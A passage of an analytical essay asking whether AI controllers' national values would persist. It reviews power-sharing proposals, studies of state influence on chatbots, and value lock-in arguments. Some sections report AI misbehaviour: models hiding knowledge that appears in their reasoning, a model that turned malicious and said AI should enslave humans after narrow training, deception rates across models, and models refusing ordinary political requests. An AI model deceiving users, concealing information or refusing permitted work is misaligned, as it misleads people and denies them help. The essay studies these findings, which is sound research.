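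An expiry date would help only if somebody could enforce it. If the United States had refused to renegotiate Intelsat, the other members could have left and launched their own satellites. Members of a superintelligence project couldn't leave and build their own if the project had already blocked every rival. They could program the AI to stop obeying the project's board on a certain date, but a board with authority to change the AI's instructions could remove the date.

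### A dictator's permanent share

A sharing agreement could also last too long. Suppose the United States and China develop superintelligence together, divide outer space in proportion to their populations, and agree that each may do as it likes with its share. If AI systems enforced the deal forever, some future dictator might have absolute power over as many as 10<sup>52</sup> people, by one rough estimate. Some longtermists find this alarming even if most of those people would have lives worth living.

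But racing also risks a permanent dictatorship. If an autocracy would get 20% of space under an agreement to divide it, and would otherwise have a 20% chance of winning all of it, the expected number of people under its rule is the same. The agreement makes a permanent dictatorship certain in part of space but prevents one from ruling everywhere. Whether that is better than racing depends on whether you care more about having some free people in every future or about having no dictatorship in most futures. The agreement is clearly worse only if democracies are very likely to win the race, or if the autocracy would become freer without a guaranteed share.

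The parties could attach conditions, such as a right for everyone to leave. That would protect people much better than a promise of non-interference, but China would join largely to protect its sovereignty and might see such a right as an attack on it.

MacAskill suggests delaying the division of space. The sun emits about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so even within our solar system, far more is at stake in space than on Earth. If nobody could claim space yet, an agreement with China would leave the CCP in charge of the 1.4 billion people it already governs. This would be bad for many of them, but no government would yet have a permanent right to rule the people of other star systems.

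### Viatopia and the long reflection

The proposals to delay and to make agreements temporary come from a more general idea. Since every past generation's utopia looks terrible to later ones, Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), also by MacAskill, recommends aiming for a halfway point, a society that is on track for a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. A society could seek things useful for almost any goal, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, peace and a low risk of catastrophe, while keeping many futures possible and helping people reflect on their values.

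MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier proposed the long reflection, in which humanity would first make itself safe from disaster and then debate what a good life is, perhaps for centuries, before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill now regards this as one form viatopia could take.

Goldstein and Salib think both ideas sound liberal but could become illiberal in practice. MacAskill formally defines viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best outcome. Goldstein and Salib imagine a small group with good morals that could seize power and end democracy. The coup would have a 20% chance of producing a society worth 50% of the maximum, while keeping democracy would certainly produce one worth 45%. The coup's expected value is only 10%, which makes it a much worse choice than democracy, yet it offers the only chance of viatopia as defined.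 MacAskill could answer that a coup would destroy the openness he wants to preserve, but then his list of desirable conditions would guide the choice and the threshold would be unnecessary.

One objection to the long reflection is that people are supposed to finish thinking before radical change begins, but economic growth would bring such change first. At 3% a year, an economy becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years, and growth on that scale changes society radically. Someone would therefore have to stop the growth, perhaps by banning space settlement and AI development. If growth may continue, it is unclear what the proposal adds, because free societies have already been reflecting for centuries. An AI could do the thinking in an hour, but people would then have to be forced to obey its conclusions or persuaded of them, and they might not be persuaded.

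This objection is convincing against a plan to freeze society for centuries, but less so against a ban on a few irreversible steps. In the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries suspended their territorial disputes over the continent, and their economies kept growing. A similar treaty for space would leave people free to trade, vote and argue on earth. Enforcement is the harder problem. Anyone strong enough to stop every company and government from taking an irreversible step, and to decide when humanity had reflected enough, would have much of the power that the proposal was meant to keep from any one actor.

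### Is the fair procedure already liberal?

Gabriel starts from the liberal premise that people are free and equal. Many defenders of Chinese traditions would reject it or interpret it differently. Bai doesn't believe in equal votes. Confucians who think a person's relationships make her who she is could object that behind the veil of ignorance, without her family or her duties, there is nobody left to choose. The CCP claims a right to lead China that doesn't depend on winning votes, and it would have to give up that claim to accept a procedure that counted every citizen equally. Yudkowsky's proposal would require a similar concession, because it would give a general secretary's wishes no extra weight.

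The procedure isn't neutral between the CCP and its critics, but it may still be less partisan than the alternatives. Gabriel accepts that non-liberal societies can have their own principles of justice, and someone can support human rights on Confucian grounds without adopting liberal views on everything else. A race, by contrast, favours the values of whoever has the most chips.

MacAskill's bargain doesn't depend on the liberal premise. Two governments that despise each other's values could agree to share the gains because each is afraid of losing. But such a bargain benefits only those who have something to offer or to threaten. MacAskill notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply essential parts of the chip industry, which would give them considerable influence early on. Nigeria has nothing comparable, so Nigerians would get a share only if the bargaining governments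 already thought they were entitled to one.

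## How a state's values get into AI systems

The carry-over claim is true only if the first controllers' values affect what their AI system does. Nobody can observe this effect in a superintelligence, but researchers have been looking for it in chatbots for several years.

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. In post-training, the company turns the model into an assistant by rewarding the kinds of answers it wants. People then give the finished model instructions. A state can influence each of these steps, including by making rules for both training stages and for the finished product.

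### Text from a controlled press

A government can influence a developer's models without contacting the developer. If it controls the newspapers and the developer collects text from the web, the model will learn from a lot of text that the government wrote or approved.

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this process for China. They compared CulturaX, a public collection of training text, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, but the share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

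*‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes how researchers gave Llama 2, an American model, extra training on such text to find out whether it would change the model's answers. After only 6,400 documents, the retrained model's answers to Chinese prompts were more pro-government than the original's nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000, its answers described China as democratic, whereas the original's had described it as an autocracy.

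The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models this way, so they asked the models the same political questions in Chinese and English. In a blind comparison, nine annotators found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries, the less free a country's press was, the more favourably models tended to describe its government in the country's own language. This result is only a correlation, and people who write in those languages may like their governments for other reasons. But the Llama experiment shows that state media can have this effect. When some of the researchers repeated the comparison on newer models, all the models still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese.

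An American lead therefore wouldn't keep the CCP's views out of AI. Someone in Vancouver who asks an American model in Chinese about Xi Jinping will probably get a more favourable answer than a neighbour who asks in English.

### Feedback from the developer

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that post-training matters more. They tested seven small models before and after it, using short stories about disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace, and the other country shoots it down and kills the crew. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably, and in a separate question which acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' roles and concentrated on stories where a preference showed up consistently in both questions. They scored each model by

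log(probability of siding with China ÷ probability of siding with the other country),

so that zero is neutral and 2.91 means odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The four Chinese models scored as follows in English:

| Model | Developer | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
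| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

All three Western models became less favourable to China in post-training. Six of the seven models therefore moved in the direction you would expect from their developer's country, but a result at least that lopsided would happen by chance one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favourable to China. Its change was too large to be an accident, and it started out neutral even though Alibaba had trained it mainly on Chinese text.

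This doesn't contradict the findings about state media. Bladon and Bent accept that a model may pick up attitudes in pre-training that a multiple-choice test doesn't reveal. They also asked about disputes between countries, whereas Waight and colleagues asked about leaders and institutions. A developer can probably use post-training to strengthen or weaken whatever the model has absorbed from its pre-training text.

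### What governments require

China regulates both the training data and the output of generative AI. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes the Interim Measures that took effect in August 2023. Generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must ensure that their training data is lawful, retrain models that produce illegal content, and pass a security assessment before releasing a service that could influence public opinion. In 2024, 238 services completed the filing process with the internet regulator. During a campaign the following year, the regulator reported that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources.

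The Chinese Communist Party's official list of core socialist values includes democracy, freedom and the rule of law. The words themselves exclude very little, and officials decide what they mean. A 2024 technical standard, on which China based a national standard that took effect in November 2025, requires developers to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions but no more than 5% of the permitted ones. A company therefore has to teach its model acceptable answers to political questions, because a model that refused them all would fail the test.

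The American rule is much narrower. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology that distorts them. A company that doesn't want federal contracts can ignore the order, and one that does can still sell a different model to everyone else. But training two models costs more than training one, so other customers may also get a model built to the government's preferences.

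A government's rules can affect even models it has no authority over. Osmonbekov describes a test by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content. The board's researchers, working from Australia, asked ten models, most of them American, for material criticising political leaders. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech, such as China and Thailand, and 14% of those about freer countries. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer against Xi and produced all five against Trump. Google's Gemini 3 Pro often cited Thai and Cambodian laws against insulting the king. But Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused no requests, so developers can avoid such refusals.

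### Whose instructions the model obeys

Suppose a security ministry uses a model to read ten million private messages and rank the senders by disloyalty. The same model might explain well why a free press matters, but as long as it does the ranking, the views it expresses elsewhere make no difference to the people on the list. This scenario is plausible, since Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on Meta's Llama.

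The opposite combination is less dangerous. A Chinese model that repeats the party line on Taiwan but otherwise obeys its owner in Lagos is an unreliable source of information, but it does not act for Beijing. That would change if it contained a hidden backdoor. American officials fear this, but Albergotti (2026) writes in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that nobody has established it with solid evidence.

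For this reason, who a model obeys probably matters more than anything it has learned to say. Training text and content rules mostly pass on official ideology, and feedback passes on the judgment of a company's staff, but an obedient model serves the aims of whoever is in charge, including aims that person would never write down.

Some developers publish the order in which their models prioritize instructions from different parties. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a "chain of command" in which the company's own rules outrank the instructions of businesses that build on its models, which outrank those of users. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar ranking but adds limits that apply to everyone. For example, Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic is trying to build AI that sometimes disobeys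 because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI could replace police officers, who sometimes disobey orders.

If AI models reliably refused illegitimate orders, it would matter less who controlled them. But Anthropic's constitution for Claude covers only the models it offers to the general public, and Anthropic could rewrite it or train a special version for a government. A government that stole the model could retrain it. A model that refuses illegitimate orders must also judge which orders are legitimate, and if it judged badly, it might defy a lawful government. As a compromise, Anthropic says Claude may decline to take part in something but shouldn't deceive its overseers or resist retraining and shutdown. This is sensible while nobody can check a model's judgment, but it means that whoever controls the training ultimately decides how the model behaves.

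### Comparing models from different countries

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison, in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, in up to six languages. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". This method is closer to ordinary use than a political questionnaire, because the models were first asked only for a description.

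American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did, and rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders less favourably. The largest regional gap was between models built in Arab countries and all the others. Models from the same country also differed clearly. Google's model favoured people with progressive views more than xAI's did, and Baidu's favoured central planning more than Alibaba's, which seemed to be aimed at foreign customers. Buyl and colleagues doubt that ideological neutrality has a clear meaning, and warn that rules demanding it invite political abuse. Their warning applies to the American order issued the following year.

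Pan and Xu tested nine models for censorship by asking them 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while no model from outside China refused more than 3%. When DeepSeek's model did answer, it was more often completely wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

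Each model refused somewhat more in Chinese than in English, but its country of origin mattered more than the language. The gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models shrank on less sensitive subjects, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply worse. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model released before the Measures took effect. These findings fit the view that regulation causes the censorship, though Pan and Xu say their study can't prove it.

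*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that sensitive material often appeared in the reasoning DeepSeek wrote out before answering, but that the answer omitted or reworded it. A user who sees only the answer can't tell that anything is missing.

In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading official Chinese narratives as American models did. In December, it reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. This measure may understate censorship, because a model that refuses to answer doesn't repeat any talking points. CAISI also belongs to a department with a stake in the result, and the department's secretary used the DeepSeek report to announce that "American AI dominates".

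More recent tests by others show that Chinese models differ a great deal. For *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked models from several countries hundreds of questions and found that some Chinese ones criticise Beijing openly. When he asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, its answer began with "Yes". But Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports a September benchmark by the German company Aleph Alpha, in which models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers on only 17% to 41% of 967 sensitive topics. The scores depend partly on definitions. Ozerov counts agreement with an official position as a pro-China lean, so a model could be rated more pro-China for a true statement that the Communist Party also makes.

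The influence sometimes extends beyond Chinese affairs. According to CEPA, Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek left out key information about Estonia's security and inserted Chinese propaganda. Some Russian models also withhold political information. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that GigaChat and YandexGPT refused to answer a very large share of Russian-language questions about political figures.

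### How deep the values go

Chinese chat services apply some censorship outside the model, using filters that can block a question or withdraw a nearly complete answer. Anyone who downloads the model and runs it on their own computer avoids these filters, but still gets the behaviour that the developer trained into the model.

Censoring a model seems to hide its knowledge rather than erase it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports an experiment with two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often refused, deflected or gave false answers. But when the researchers asked them to judge whether their own answers were true, they did almost as well as an uncensored model.

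In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues gave models American, British, Soviet and Chinese accounts of the same historical events. The models favoured particular countries' versions, and simple instructions to avoid bias had little effect.

Perplexity's uncensored version of DeepSeek's R1 suggested that further training can do much more. More recently, the American company CTGT trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Albergotti reports that DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new model answered that there was evidence that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts and found that the censorship had not carried over, but it tested only one pair of models and doesn't know why this happened.

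Others have had less success. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which R1's censorship did pass to models distilled from it. Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI* summarises a China Media Project report, which found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance in them. The choice of training examples may explain the difference. CTGT designed its student model for financial work, and a model trained on few political answers has less opportunity to copy them.

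The ideology a model acquires in training is hard for an ordinary user to remove, but much easier to change for someone with a copy of the model, suitable examples and enough computing power. Training on a few thousand state-media documents was enough to move Llama 2 towards Beijing's views. A government that obtained a liberal model could presumably do the same on purpose, so the model's liberal values are secure only while its liberal controller keeps control of its training.

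### Does censorship teach deception?

A model that learns to hide what it knows about Tiananmen might learn to hide other things, including its own goals. If so, Chinese censorship would make loss of control more likely. That would give even someone who doesn't care about free speech a reason to prefer an American lead.

Some indirect evidence supports this. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) recounts an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o on the narrow task of writing insecure code. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans. It behaved badly on about 20% of the unrelated tasks, up from none before the training. In another experiment, a training set with only 1% bad examples reduced honest behaviour by more than 20%. Both experiments show that bad behaviour can spread well beyond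 the task on which a model learned it, though neither involved political censorship.

Direct comparisons haven't found Chinese models to be more deceptive than American ones. In one test of open models, the Chinese model GLM-5 had the lowest deception rate, at 14.5%, while OpenAI's two gpt-oss models had rates of 47% and 59%. In LieCraft, a game in which players have hidden roles, Claude 3.7 was the best deceiver, followed by GPT-4o, and the Chinese models did worse than both. But these models differ in size, age and nearly everything about their training, so the results can't isolate the effect of censorship.

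A better experiment, which nobody seems to have published, would take two copies of one model, train only one of them to censor, and then test both for honesty about unrelated matters, such as whether they had finished a task.

The kind of censorship probably matters. A model that says a subject is beyond its scope is openly withholding information, much as American models do when asked for a drug recipe. Claiming that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist is closer to lying, if the model has learned who he really was. The Chinese standard penalises models that refuse too often, so it may push developers away from open refusals and towards misleading answers, which would be worse if dishonesty spreads.

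### From chatbots to superintelligence

Present-day models are good evidence that companies will adapt their products to a government's rules, and that a censored press can influence even the models of foreign developers who have no wish to spread its views. There is no obvious reason for either to stop as AI becomes more capable.

These tests are much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do. Nearly all of them measure a model's statements about politics, not whether it would help the security ministry with its list. A model could criticise Beijing in every conversation and still help. The tests also use products that anyone can buy or download. A government's own version might have different training and no published constitution, and outsiders could not test it.

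Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily free a system from its training. A superintelligence would know what happened in Tiananmen Square, but the censored Qwen models apparently have this information too. What a superintelligence did with that knowledge would depend on the goals it had acquired.

Those goals might also change as AI systems train their successors. Distillation is the closest process researchers can study today, and the evidence is mixed. Censorship passed from R1 to its student models but not from V4 Flash to CTGT's. In both cases, people chose the training examples and could test the result. If AI systems took over that work too, a controller who wanted to preserve his values would need a way to check every generation, perhaps with help from the systems being checked.

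## Whether the first controllers' values would last

The first controllers of a superintelligence could give it their values without making them permanent. Some past rulers tried to make their values last and failed. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten replaced his country's gods with a single sun god, and his successors restored the old ones within a few years of his death. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. If the controllers of powerful AI also failed, their values would be temporary, and it would matter much less which country they came from.

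### Why regimes have changed

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that the deaths of leaders did more than anything else to change Soviet and Chinese communism. On Econlib (2005), he points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Caplan thinks foreign countries also contributed, because Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly from seeing that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

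In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman ask which causes like these would still operate once AGI exists.

| Cause of change | Past example | How AI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The leader dies | Deng abandons many of Mao's policies | Medicine stops ageing, or an AI system that never dies takes over |
| Supporters desert | An army launches a coup or lets one happen | AI systems that share the regime's goals replace soldiers and police |
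| Subjects rebel | A revolution succeeds although the army resists it | The regime's lead in weapons and surveillance becomes too large |
| Rivals compete | The Spanish and their native allies conquer the Aztecs | One power or a world government leaves no outsiders |
| Inventions favour new values | Printing helps Protestantism to spread | Inventions run out, or none is big enough to unseat a dominant regime |

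The evidence on death is less clear than Caplan suggests. Finnveden and his co-authors mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both findings can be right, because Stalin and Mao were unusually secure, and death is the main threat to a ruler who has dealt with all the others. To use invented figures, a dictator with an 8% chance of being overthrown each year and a 2% chance of dying would last ten years on average. Without the risk of death he would last twelve and a half years, and without the risk of overthrow, fifty. If both risks disappeared, he could stay indefinitely. Removing one cause of change may therefore make little difference, but AI might remove several at about the same time.

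### An institution that never forgets its founders

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by William MacAskill, describes how a dominant power could keep a constitution in force. The power would align an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, give it authority over military and police robots, and store copies of it in many places. As later systems learned and changed, the power would restart the original AGI to check whether they still had the original goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what they meant.

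Storing the founders' values accurately would be fairly easy. Suppose the institution keeps several copies and trusts the majority, and each copy has a 1% chance of random damage. The majority would be wrong about once in 3,400 cases with three copies and about once in 100,000 with five. This works only if accidents damage the copies independently, so the institution would keep them far apart.

Watching the population would be affordable too. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that enough chips to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022, so a full-time AI watcher for one citizen would have cost about $88,000 a year. Computing has historically become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. At that rate, the same watcher would cost between $300 and $15,000 a year ten years later. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a dominant regime would need such extreme surveillance,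 since it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or escaping into space.

Keeping the AI systems' goals from drifting would be harder. An AI has to learn new facts to be useful, and learning might change its goals, as it does with people. The institution could reset its systems often, or let many copies vote on difficult cases. If some arguments kept changing the systems' views, it could ban those arguments, and in the extreme case halt philosophy and technology altogether. Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate internal drift almost completely, but they are less sure of this than of the rest of their argument. They claim that such an institution is feasible but don't predict that anyone will build one. They also assume that alignment is solved and that the institution has no serious military or economic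 rivals. The lack of rivals is especially important for an institution that has halted philosophy and technology.

### Long lives, designed minds and distant stars

Values could also last because the people who hold them, or AI copies of those people, stay in power. MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, had been able to train an AGI to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, leaving nobody inside the regime to succeed him with different ideas.

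A mortal ruler might still choose what the next generation believes. Most new minds will probably be AI systems whose makers select their preferences, and parents may eventually be able to select their children's. A dictator could then govern people who sincerely loved him, so he would not need a secret police. Adults could also edit their own preferences and beliefs. A believer might make himself incapable of doubting his religion, perhaps to show other believers that he is loyal.

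This technology could also freeze a democracy's values. If moral progress depends partly on children growing up to disagree with their parents, it may stop once parents can choose children who will agree with them. The argument that democracies are better at correcting moral mistakes depends on this not happening.

Several powers could also each lock in their own values indefinitely if defending territory were always much easier than conquering it. MacAskill thinks this is probably true of star systems. Defenders could see an invading fleet years before it arrived, while the invaders would know only where their targets used to be. Defenders could also surround their system with dust, because hitting even a speck at close to the speed of light causes a violent explosion. Whoever settled a star first might therefore keep it forever. Settlement could begin soon after an intelligence explosion,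 a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, because sending small probes to every star in the Milky Way and to other galaxies would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. A country's share of power during a few early decades could then become permanent.

### How much this century might settle

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. A fall of that size would still leave a great deal undecided. Suppose the long-run future will be either good or bad, and the two are equally likely today. After a one-third fall in variance, a well-informed observer in 2100 would put the chance of a good future at about 79% if this century's events had gone well, and at about 21% if they had gone badly.

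He attributes most of the reduction to things other than human extinction or AI systems taking control. These include which country becomes dominant, how space is divided and the possibility that one person seizes power, so we can't tell from his estimate how much depends on the leading country. The estimate is also a personal judgement rather than a calculation, and it rests partly on his view, in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, that there is a better than one in three chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years.

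MacAskill allows that an American or a Chinese hegemon might change its form of government completely over the centuries. Its early dominance would still have lasting effects if the world ended up different from how it would have been under the other country's dominance.

### The arithmetic of surviving for ever

If a regime has a constant 1% chance of collapse in each period, its chance of surviving *n* periods is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. This drops below 1% at 459 periods. But suppose that the regime uses each period to halve the risk in the next one. Its chance of surviving for ever is then

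(1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.005)(1 − 0.0025)… ≈ 0.98.

The risks of all the periods add up to only 2%, however long the regime lasts. The table also shows a regime whose risk falls more slowly, with each period's risk equal to 1% divided by the period's number.

| Risk of collapse | Survives 10 periods | 100 periods | 459 periods | 1 million periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 90% | 37% | 1% | almost 0% |
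| 1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4%… | 97% | 95% | 94% | 87% |
| 1%, then 1/2%, 1/4%, 1/8%… | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

A regime can last forever only if its risks of collapse in each future period add up to a finite number. For the regime in the middle row, the sum is infinite, so it will certainly collapse eventually, but it would probably last more than a million periods first. For the people living under it, this is hardly better than a permanent regime.

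MacAskill calls the process behind the bottom row "lock-in escape velocity", after the term in ageing research for the point at which life expectancy grows faster than people age. The leaders of a world government who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure another forty. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control. Finnveden and colleagues add that a regime could make itself secure first and decide later which values to preserve.

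MacAskill thinks the American founders may already have succeeded in making their values last. Their constitution has kept some liberal values influential for more than two centuries, and if the United States built superintelligence first, AI-enforced institutions might preserve them for much longer.

This depends on the risk continuing to fall. If it reached one in ten thousand per period and stayed there, the regime would have an even chance of collapsing within about 7,000 periods. The risk might well stop falling, because some dangers don't shrink with practice. For example, adding more copies of the AI doesn't reduce the danger from a flaw they all share. Kings and dictators also worked hard to entrench themselves, but their rivals learned from experience too.

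### Hanson's doubts

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) replies to an earlier version of this argument in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He denies that immortality produces stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Individual people change their minds within one lifetime. Software doesn't die either, but it changes and gradually stops working well.

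Finnveden and his co-authors can answer part of this, since an AI-run institution, unlike a nation, could restart its founders. But a restarted founder would know nothing about the world he had to judge, and whoever briefed him could influence his verdict. They suggest briefing several copies in different ways and letting them debate. That would help unless all the briefings were slanted the same way, which is likely if the same regime writes them.

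Hanson also doubts that anyone will take over the world. He thinks only one scenario in MacAskill's book could produce a permanent ruler, that of a single AI suddenly outgrowing everybody else, and he considers it unlikely. MacAskill's later essay still relies on a similar scenario, because he expects even a small lead could become decisive during an intelligence explosion. Amodei's more recent claim that self-improvement has begun makes a sudden advantage less far-fetched, although the American lead over China hasn't yet grown.

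If several powers survive, competition among them may select the values that last. A regime that spends a tenth of its income on monuments to its founder will grow more slowly than one that invests the money. The first controllers' values would then persist only if they helped their holders compete. A reader of Forethought's newsletter raises the same objection by asking why immortal institutions with conflicting values wouldn't be subject to natural selection.

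If alignment works for any goal, competition might select for patience and skill without favouring particular ultimate values. An AI that wants monuments, for example, can compete as ruthlessly as any other and put off building them until it is safe. This is less true of values that restrict *how* an AI may compete. An AI that refuses to deceive people or spy on them can't postpone those scruples until it has won. Liberal values consist largely of such restrictions, so competition may threaten them more than it threatens a ruler's wish for glory.

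Hanson adds that even a power that ruled the earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, though that would not help anyone it ruled before then. His more practical warning concerns the proposals for preventing lock-in in MacAskill's book, which include the long reflection and international limits on how populous a country could become. Hanson thinks a central body strong enough to enforce these policies might itself freeze the world's values, and much faster than competition would. MacAskill recognises part of this difficulty and calls it the "lock-in paradox", because people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in. He and Hanson disagree about whether central control or uncontrolled competition is the greater danger. Hanson is more persuasive if a sudden takeover is unlikely, since uncontrolled competition would then leave more time for values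 to change.

### Why autocracies have softened

The CCP's present values would matter less if it became much freer within a few generations. Some autocracies have become freer. The Soviet Union and China eased repression after Stalin and Mao died, and South Korea and Taiwan turned from dictatorships into democracies starting in the late 1980s.

But most of these changes had causes that AI might remove. Other leaders changed Stalin's and Mao's policies only after the two men died. South Korea's generals allowed free presidential elections after enormous street protests in 1987, and a government with AI police and soldiers would have less to fear from protesters. Taiwan depended on the United States for its defence, whereas a dominant superpower would not need another country's protection. Autocracies can also become harsher, and MacAskill lists Russia, Turkey and Belarus among the countries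 whose leaders have recently extended their power. Past liberalisation is therefore a reason to expect change in China if it remains one power among several, but a much weaker reason if the party gains a decisive strategic advantage.

A ruler could still choose to loosen control. Some longtermists expect a perfectly secure government to tolerate more dissent, but it could do so without letting critics change anything.

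### Would different rulers reach the same values?

If an American and a Chinese controller each spent many years thinking about ethics with superintelligent advisers and reached the same conclusions, their starting values would hardly matter. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, reports that a surprising number of people who read early drafts thought even a dictator might work out what was truly good and then do it.

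Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt this. People today agree on the value of things like health and wealth, but those are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who thinks people should get what they want would both cure malaria. With unlimited technology, the first might fill planets with minds that feel constant bliss and have hardly any desires, which the second might consider nearly worthless. Similarly, two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

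Past moral progress isn't much more reassuring. Liberal values might have spread because of which countries happened to industrialise first and win the major wars. Enslaved people and women also campaigned for their own rights, but chickens can't do that, and neither could digital minds designed to enjoy servitude.

Wealth might make rulers more generous, since there is a limit to what most people can usefully spend on themselves. But the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Rulers may also want things that have no limit, such as more galaxies than a rival has.

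In their main argument, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants. If there are, superintelligent advisers might discover them, but the truth could be so strange that people would refuse to act on it, or would avoid learning it in case it changed them. If there are no such truths, nothing leads people with different starting points to the same answer. Even two people who wanted to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which experiences were best and what kind of brain or computer could produce them most efficiently.

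This is a good argument against expecting precise agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill need precise agreement because they think only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, but a looser agreement would be enough for many other people. If both rulers, on reflection, rejected torture and made sure everyone had a free and comfortable life, the woman in Lagos could reasonably stop worrying about which of them had won.

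Nationality looks less important however much people's considered values would converge. If nearly all humans would converge, with or without AI systems, American and Chinese rulers would end up with the same values. If nobody would, a voter in Ohio has little reason to think an American president's considered values would match hers. Nationality would be decisive only if Americans tended to converge on one view and Chinese people on another. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that possibility but think shared preferences are too vague to lead a whole group to one precise view.

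The controller also has to be willing to reflect. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their aims rather than whether those aims are mistaken. A party that claims the right to rule because its doctrine is correct has an especially strong reason not to question it. Political systems could therefore matter a great deal here even if nationality doesn't.

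### Trade, and why a dictator has no partners

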